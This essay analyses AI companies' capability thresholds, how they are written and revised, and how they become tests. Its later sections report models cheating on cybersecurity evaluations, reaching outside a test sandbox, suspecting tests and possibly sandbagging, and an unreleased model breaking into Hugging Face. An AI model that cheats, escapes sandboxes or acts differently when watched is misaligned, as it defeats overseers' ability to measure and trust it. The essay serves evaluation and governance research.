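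Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, so a model could cross a threshold at OpenAI for its hacking ability alone and cross none at Anthropic. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* "critical capability levels", and the September 2025 version includes one for cyberattacks.

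| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company must or plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Add safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
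| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Review the safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its existing protections |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Strengthen security and monitoring, and publish reports that outsiders review |

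OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds mostly describe things a tester can watch a model do. DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so the tester also has to estimate who would use the model and how much damage they would cause. Expected harm is closer to what a safety rule is meant to limit, but two competent teams are less likely to agree on an estimate of it than on what they saw a model do.

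Even the numerical terms in Anthropic's research threshold need explanation. A "competitive cost" is one within a factor of five. For "double the rate of progress", Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Someone who doubled the nine instead would get 18 and conclude much too early that the threshold had been crossed.

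The calculation is clear once explained, but the baseline is harder to determine. Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and nobody can observe that rate once AI does much of the work. It must also be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

### The Critical cybersecurity threshold, phrase by phrase

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "without human intervention". These exploits must be "of all severity levels" and must succeed against "many hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" means strengthened against attack. Alternatively, the model can devise and carry out "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, "given only a high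 level desired goal".

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI found for the first time that a model, Astra, met this threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The announcement works somewhat like a precedent because it shows how OpenAI interprets its own wording.

Security specialists commonly grade flaws as low, medium, high or critical. "Of all severity levels" could mean that the model must produce an exploit at every grade, or that its exploits must extend to the most serious grade. Under the first reading, a model that found only the most serious flaws would not meet the threshold, although it would be more dangerous than one that also spent time on trivial flaws. The second reading therefore fits the threshold's purpose better. It also fits OpenAI's evidence, which included a test on 20 recent high-severity flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, but no results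 for minor flaws.

The word "many" doesn't specify a number of systems. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These tests covered two systems if a "system" is a product, but they may have covered millions if it is an installed copy. Two products are also a small sample, because a model that could break only half of all hardened products would have a one-in-four chance of breaking both of two chosen at random.

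"Hardened" is a matter of degree. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so the Critical threshold presumably involves targets with stronger defenses, but the framework doesn't specify how much stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on an earlier model, partly clarifies the term by explaining that OpenAI's practice networks are not hardened targets because they lack defenses and monitoring that could disrupt an attack. Hardened targets will also become more difficult to attack over time, as software makers fix the flaws that earlier models found.

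It is also unclear whether a browser is a "critical" system. The framework gives military and industrial systems as examples of what attackers might reach. A browser is neither, but people who run power stations use browsers.

"Without human intervention" probably means without help after the start, since someone has to choose the target and start the model. It is still unclear whether restarting a crashed program or approving a command counts as intervention. In its summary of the Astra finding, OpenAI rephrased the condition as "without a person guiding each step". Read literally, this is looser, because it would be met even if an engineer intervened to guide three steps out of fifty.

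The second route depends on what "novel" means. The framework's examples of novel operations include attacks that use novel zero-days. If a novel zero-day is enough to make a strategy novel, the second route largely repeats the first. If the plan itself has to be new, few human attackers would qualify.

The table applies a strict and a loose reading of the first route to four invented models.

| Invented model | Strict reading | Loose reading |
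|---|---|---|
| Exploits flaws of every grade in fifty well-defended products, with no help | Critical | Critical |
| Exploits only the most serious flaws in three well-defended products, with no help | Not Critical | Critical |
| Exploits flaws of every grade in fifty well-defended products, but an engineer approves two commands | Not Critical | Critical |
| Exploits flaws only in cheap, poorly defended home routers | Not Critical | Not Critical |

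In Solum's terms, the threshold is determinate for the first and last models and underdeterminate for the two in between. A developer whose models improve in large jumps might skip the doubtful range, but one that releases a slightly better model every few months will probably have to classify several models within it.

### The threshold and the five conditions

The Critical threshold fails the condition about context because "many", "hardened" and "critical" all depend on context for their meaning. The framework does explain the risk that each threshold addresses, which gives officials a common purpose to reason from. As in Fuller's case of the truck in the park, the purpose helps only if officials agree on how far it can change the meaning of the words.

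It comes closest to meeting the condition about conflict, because the two routes are alternatives and so cannot require opposite results. Conflicts are more likely between documents. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which acknowledges that it and the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, while California's law starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI can satisfy both by following the stricter one, as a developer can with the two states' reporting deadlines.

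Interpreters agree on what some of the terms in these thresholds mean. Security specialists, for example, agree on what a zero-day is and can run an exploit to see whether it works, but they have no comparable agreement about what counts as "novel strategies".

Hacking is complex, it changes quickly and a lot of money depends on it. Braithwaite expects precise rules to fail in these circumstances. A list of specific products that a model must break into would be easier to apply than the present wording, but a model could become very dangerous without breaking into any of them.

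The condition about settlement holds only inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decides under the oversight of a board committee, so OpenAI can always reach a final answer. But the decision reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, so another company with the same wording and the same test results could reach a different answer.

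### How the companies have rewritten their thresholds

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because OpenAI had not used them in practice. OpenAI described the result as "two clear thresholds" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, calls the High cybersecurity threshold "pretty vague". It also objects to the word "automating", because AI might greatly increase what human hackers can do before it automates their work. The threshold would then be under-inclusive. The commentary also finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse. This may be the more serious gap, because a company can agree that a model has crossed the threshold and still do little about it.

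OpenAI is rewriting the framework again. It announced the rewrite on August 18, 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needs a broader approach covering all of training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges precautions by stage, from research to internal use to public release.

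Anthropic has revised its policy more often, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Even precise parts of the early policy caused trouble. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It found the definition of the interval ambiguous, so it clarified the definition, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. It had also changed some test tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an update. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) says it learned in 2024 that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company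 needed to track its compliance better.

By early 2026, models near a threshold were the harder problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

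Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated its plans for itself, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It no longer commits to following those recommendations even if other developers don't.

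Anthropic's other stated reason is that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what a good argument is, and thinks that third parties should ultimately judge the arguments.

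Critics can argue that the revision replaced a promise to pause with a promise to pause when Anthropic thinks a pause would be useful. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges what counts as "clear", "soon" and "significant", and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds.

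A defender can reply that the old promise also depended on Anthropic's judgment, since Anthropic decided whether a model was far enough from a threshold. A company might also break an absolute promise under pressure, which would leave the public less protected than an honest conditional one would. OpenAI has had a similar condition since 2025, which lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, as long as OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

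The reply is fair about thresholds but weaker about consequences. Under the early policy, outsiders might not have known whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they knew what Anthropic had promised to do if it had. The revision made Anthropic's response uncertain as well.

Rewriting can also make a threshold more determinate. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework referred to AI progress fast enough to "compress two years" into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of progress in AI's overall abilities or doubling researchers' productivity, which may not have the same effect. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, whereas a court might have waited years for a case that raised the question. But Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so similar models released a few months apart could fall under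 different wording.

### Treating a model as over the line

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but the GPT-5.3-Codex system card explains that the company applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It then chose a test and set a pass mark for each skill. Earlier models failed at least one test. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

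OpenAI considers passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the High threshold, because the tests are easier than real attacks in some ways. Tests of this kind can rule out that a model has reached the threshold but can never confirm it. A company that waited for proof before adding safeguards could therefore keep releasing models without them, even if the models passed every test. The precautionary default prevents this by treating a model as above the threshold unless the company can show otherwise.

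| Evidence | Is the model High? | Safeguards if the company needs proof | Safeguards under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails at least one test | No | No | No |
| It passes all three tests | Unknown | No | Yes |
| It passes all three, and further evidence confirms the ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under this default, officials only have to agree on whether the evidence rules out that the model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", not on whether it can. When pass marks settle that question, the decision becomes much more determinate, since anyone with the scores will reach the same result. But the decision is only as valid as the tests, and if a model can be dangerous without one of the three skills, OpenAI will wrongly clear it.

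Without pass marks, "cannot rule out" is itself vague. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit, a dangerous model without safeguards costs 20, and p is the probability that the model is over the threshold. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice on average if

20p > 1 − p

which is true when p is greater than 1/21, or about 5%. Two officials who both put the probability at 5% might still disagree about whether that counts as ruling the danger out, because they disagree about the costs.

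The default developed gradually. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, it applied the same reasoning to the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The positive finding came 25 days later, so the default had brought in stricter controls before OpenAI was sure that it needed them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the model's release on September 3.

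Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model was below the research threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Crossing the threshold would have required much the same kind of document.

A precautionary default is over-inclusive by design. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including by people defending computer systems. Once a company treats every new model as High, that threshold also stops distinguishing between models, and only the next threshold can affect the company's decisions.

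The default also gives companies a reason to choose tests that their models will fail, since a failed test rules out the danger. OpenAI reduces this risk by counting a refusal to answer as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model cannot appear less capable by declining dangerous questions. An outsider would still have to check that the tests and pass marks were reasonable.

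### Principles first and rules later

The vagueness of these thresholds may be appropriate for now. Schuett and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules for advanced AI would quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking by developers. They recommend that governments first require developers to follow broad principles of safe development, and write specific rules later. They also want regulators to closely supervise how developers follow the principles, and governments to urgently build up the regulators' expertise.

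The recommendation assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly. This is still true of most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic's difficulty in specifying evaluations suggests. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because OpenAI has now watched a model break through a hardened browser. Even there, the pace of change makes precise rules risky. Axios reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025, so a rule based on the August scores would have been out of date within months.

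Schuett and colleagues also assume that many safety practices are immature, which is now only partly true. Anthropic describes outside review of its risk reports as an experiment, because no established organizations or procedures exist for it. Monitoring is more developed. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August 2026, an automated system monitors training runs and evaluations in which the company's more capable models use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

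A third assumption is that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. They probably still are, since they know their own models best. But Anthropic revised its policy on the grounds that competition can put a careful developer at a disadvantage. A developer may therefore be badly placed to decide how much delay a safeguard is worth, even if it knows best how to build one.

The proposal also depends on close supervision, which voluntary frameworks don't provide. California requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them choose the thresholds in it. The British financial regulator's principles worked partly because firms expected the regulator to apply them. Without such a regulator, developers have the freedom that principles give with little of the oversight meant to accompany it.

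This is the best argument for some firm rules now. A rule that binds every developer also addresses the collective action problem, because no company loses ground to a less careful competitor by obeying it. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI itself called for common limits. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. It suggested using perplexity, as the closest available measure of a model's general intelligence, together with other tests.

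Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually appear, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Two teams that use the same model and text should get the same number, so the measure could be very reliable. But the figure changes with the text and with how a model divides it into tokens, so a rule would have to fix both. Perplexity is also a proxy for capability, like training compute. A model that predicts text well is likely to be capable, but its perplexity doesn't show whether it can hack into a power station or whether its safeguards work.

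Firm rules are easier to defend for developers' procedures than for models' abilities. Regulators don't yet know how to define a dangerous level of hacking ability in a way that will last, but they could require every developer to pause a training run after an unresolved alarm, as OpenAI now expects its staff to do. They could also make the precautionary default compulsory by giving developers a fixed number of days to show that a model is below a threshold before the safeguards become mandatory. Officials could easily check whether the deadline had passed, though they would still need to judge whether the developer's evidence was good enough.

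## Turning a capability threshold into a test

Developers can show that a model is below a capability threshold only by testing it, and the wording of a threshold rarely specifies the test. Testers have to choose tasks that represent the ability, decide how much effort to put into elicitation, run the model, score the results, compare the score with a cut-off and ask experts to interpret the result. If a threshold covers any model that can "complete most professional hacking tasks without help", two competent teams could test the same model in quite different ways.

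| Step | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks | Exercises from hacking contests | Simulated company networks |
| Set elicitation effort | Basic tools, one attempt per task | Custom tools, twelve attempts per task |
| Run the model | Without web access | With web access |
| Score the runs | A refusal is a failure | A refusal is a success |
| Compare with a cut-off | The median expert's score | A score that only one expert in five beats |
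| Ask experts | The developer's own staff | Outside specialists |

The threshold permits both teams' choices. If those choices lead to different verdicts, the threshold is underdeterminate for that model, however carefully both teams work.

### Tasks, tools and attempts

OpenAI made several such choices when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking ability in early 2026. One test used exercises from professional hacking contests and measured how often the model solved an exercise at least once in twelve attempts. Another test, CVE-Bench, used real flaws in web applications and measured how often a single attempt succeeded, because OpenAI wanted to know how consistent the model was.

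Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on how many attempts the test allows. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every task, it scores 10% when each attempt counts separately. If one success in twelve attempts is enough to pass a task, it scores 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model would be well below the threshold on the first measure and well above it on the second. Which measure is better depends on the attacker the threshold is about, because some attackers can fail eleven times and still try again, while others would give themselves away at the first failure.

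Testers also decide how much information the model gets. In CVE-Bench, OpenAI withheld both the description of each flaw and the application's source code, which made the tasks harder. It switched off web browsing for one biology test so that the model couldn't look up the answers. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks. The model scored 90% on those, so its score on all 40 could have been between about 77% and 92%.

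Changing the tasks can also change a measured trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the number taking people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, the new estimated rate of progress was much higher.

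Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, where success is easy to check. Choosing tasks that are easy to check makes testers agree more often about scores, but those scores may be a poor guide to how well a model does work that is harder to judge.

### Scores and cut-offs

Refusals can change a score a great deal. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or deliberately held back on 30% of questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly, gets 30% wrong and refuses the rest would score 40% if refusals count as failures, 57% if testers leave them out and 70% if they count as successes. OpenAI treats refusals as successes, which would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

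Testers must also decide what to do about cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this as taking a shortcut to the goal that breaks a stated rule or goes outside what the task allows. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and caught all five cheating. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

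If a model reaches the goal in 52 runs out of 100 but cheats in 8 of those 52, a team that counts the cheating runs will score it at 52%, and a team that excludes them will score it at 44%. The purpose of the threshold gives some guidance on which runs to count. A model that looks up the answer to an exercise has shown little skill, but one that breaks into a system outside the exercise may have shown the very ability that worries people. Testers would have to read the runs to tell which kind of cheating occurred, and they could disagree.

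Developers often take their cut-offs from human experts, so the cut-off depends on which experts they choose and how they score them. On one OpenAI biology test, 19 scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. A model that scored 48% would do better than the typical expert but worse than the group. For another test, OpenAI used the 80th percentile score of 12 experts, which was 36.4%. With so few people, that figure depends mostly on the second or third best scorer, so a different dozen could easily have produced a different cut-off.

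### Sampling error near a cut-off

Teams that make all the same choices can still get different results by chance. Suppose a model is over the line if it succeeds on at least 50% of tasks, and its true success rate is 45%. A team gives it 50 independent tasks. The probability of exactly k successes is

C(50, k) × 0.45ᵏ × 0.55⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 50. Adding up these probabilities from k = 25 to k = 50 gives 0.284, so the team wrongly puts the model over the line more than a quarter of the time. The probability that two such teams disagree is

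2 × 0.284 × (1 − 0.284) = 0.41

If each team uses 500 tasks, the probability of a wrong verdict falls to about 0.014 and the teams disagree about 3% of the time. Extra tasks narrow the range of models for which verdicts are unreliable, but they don't help with a model whose true rate is exactly 50%, because each team is still about equally likely to reach either verdict.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 50 tasks come in ten groups of five, and one trick solves every task in a group, the test effectively has only ten tasks. The team would then judge the model to be over the threshold about half the time.

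Adding more tasks to a test does not correct for choosing them badly. Suppose a model succeeds on 65% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. One team draws tasks at random from a pool that is 60% easy, where the model's true success rate is 45%. Another team uses a pool that is 80% easy, where the true rate is 55%. The table shows how often two teams would reach opposite verdicts.

| | 50 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
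|---|---|---|
| Both teams use the pool that is 60% easy | 41% | 3% |
| Each team uses a different pool | 63% | 98% |

A longer test measures the model's success on a particular pool more accurately, so two teams with different pools will disagree almost every time. If both teams use the same unsuitable pool, they will agree but both be wrong.

### An estimate of 1.88 and a line at 2

Anthropic had a result this close to a cut-off in November 2026. One of its thresholds for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which it tracks with an index of benchmark scores. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The best estimate was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more.

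Anthropic concluded that using Mythos 5.2 did not double its pace of research. Mowshowitz objects that nobody can rule out a doubling from these numbers. A team that followed OpenAI's precautionary default would therefore treat the model as over the threshold, while a team that went by the best estimate would not. Both would be using the numbers properly but requiring different degrees of certainty. Anthropic announced the day after the release that it had met the threshold anyway, because the policy also covers acceleration that it expects from future models.

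METR made its own estimate after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the result as 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. A confidence interval covers only chance variation within one method, so it can badly understate how much two teams' estimates might differ.

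### Trials with people

Many biological thresholds concern how much a model helps a person. A trial can measure this directly, unlike a quiz for the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

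| Result | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully (all participants) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully (regular attenders) | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as favorable to the AI group as the one observed, if the models had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05. One expert could cite the first row to conclude that the models gave no measurable help, while another could cite the last row, and the fact that more of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps, as evidence that they helped. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the core tasks as their main measure before they saw the data, so they could not pick whichever row suited them.

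The main comparison is also imprecise, because only nine people finished the core tasks. The AI group's true chance of finishing could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models were harmless, though it shows that using models with high benchmark scores had not made novices competent virologists.

Elicitation is a problem here too, because it depends on how well the participants use the models. They had four hours of training, but many struggled to get accurate answers for one of the harder tasks. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skillful users might have gotten more out of the same models, and newer models might have required less skill to use. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, developers were already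 releasing more capable models.

Researchers must decide even who counts as a "novice". Half of Hong and colleagues' participants came from biological fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studied computer-based work, recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience to do coding tasks. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to someone with "basic technical training", which describes some people in each of these groups better than others.

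### Saturated tests and expert judgment

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a less dangerous one. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.2 has essentially saturated ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests Anthropic uses. Testers who run out of hard tasks have to rely more on human judgment.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Recent models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

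Five people initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and later explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

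METR had other criticisms of the survey. The lowest possible answer was "<50% chance", so a unanimous result could mean a risk of 1% or 49%. Staff read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could push the results in one direction even if nobody applied pressure. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

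METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. The two organizations' agreement is therefore poor evidence that the threshold was clear. In the survey, some of Anthropic's own staff had a different threshold in mind from the one the company meant, which is better evidence that the threshold was unclear.

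Staff are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company.

Evidence from outside specialists can also conflict. To test Mythos 5.2 against its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had participants work with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios. Most participants, 13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other, thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above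 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with that verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic had not named one. Another company could have given the participants' opinions more weight than the feasibility scores and reached the opposite verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, placed that model below the same threshold "with some uncertainty".

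### Models that suspect a test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use. Recent models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the finished model voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

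A model's suspicion that it is being tested would be harmless if it changed nothing, so Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the behavior better or worse.

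If a model behaves very differently when it suspects a test, the verdict depends on how realistic the test seems to it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary cases but in only 2% when it suspects a test. One team writes realistic scenarios that arouse suspicion half the time, and it measures a rate of 6%. Another team's scenarios arouse suspicion 96% of the time, and it measures 2.3%. If the limit is 5%, the model fails the first team's test and passes the second's. A park keeper may read "vehicle" differently in different settings, but the truck stays the same. The model's behavior changes with the setting, much as nursing homes staged activities for their inspectors.

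Anthropic's sandbox tests show the difficulty. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a model, and Anthropic deliberately weakened one to test whether models would escape. Across more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is well within sampling error. The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance, but the rates alone cannot show how much of it comes from better behavior rather than greater suspicion of being tested.

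Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report warned of a related problem, that models might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests for dangerous capabilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports one possible motive, that a low score could improve a model's chances of release. A low score would then be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped it conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. AISI now finds that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening.

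### Fixed protocols and outside replication

Much of this disagreement comes from choices that a protocol could settle in advance for all developers. It could fix the pool of tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and cheating, the cut-off, and the certainty required. Developers could register all of this before they run the model. Mowshowitz would then know what number counts as too high, and a company under pressure to release a model would find it harder to dismiss a score after seeing it.

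A rule can build the required certainty into its cut-off. On a 50-task test, it could clear a model only if the model solves 18 or fewer, which is about two standard errors below 50%. Two teams testing the model with a true rate of 45% would then disagree 22% of the time instead of 41%, because both would usually decline to clear it. Some cases would still be doubtful, because teams would split about evenly over models with a true rate near 36%. But those models are much further below 50%, so clearing one by luck does less damage.

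A written protocol also lets outsiders repeat the test. In 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report March*, 2026). AISI has published parts of the software behind its evaluations. Outside testers can catch errors that insiders miss or have reasons to overlook. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not yet doubled the pace of progress (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

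A third team could not repeat that review, so it was not a full replication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. More access would therefore have helped outsiders check the verdict, but they might still have disagreed with it.

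The main objection to fixed tests is that developers can train for them. A developer might do this deliberately or just let published questions into its training data, and either way the score would no longer measure the ability. Fixed tests also go out of date. OpenAI removed trivial tasks from its hacking exercises in July 2025, and it added scenarios to its simulated networks for three system cards between August 2025 and February 2026. A law that fixed the original tasks would have left testers using exercises that were no longer informative about new models.

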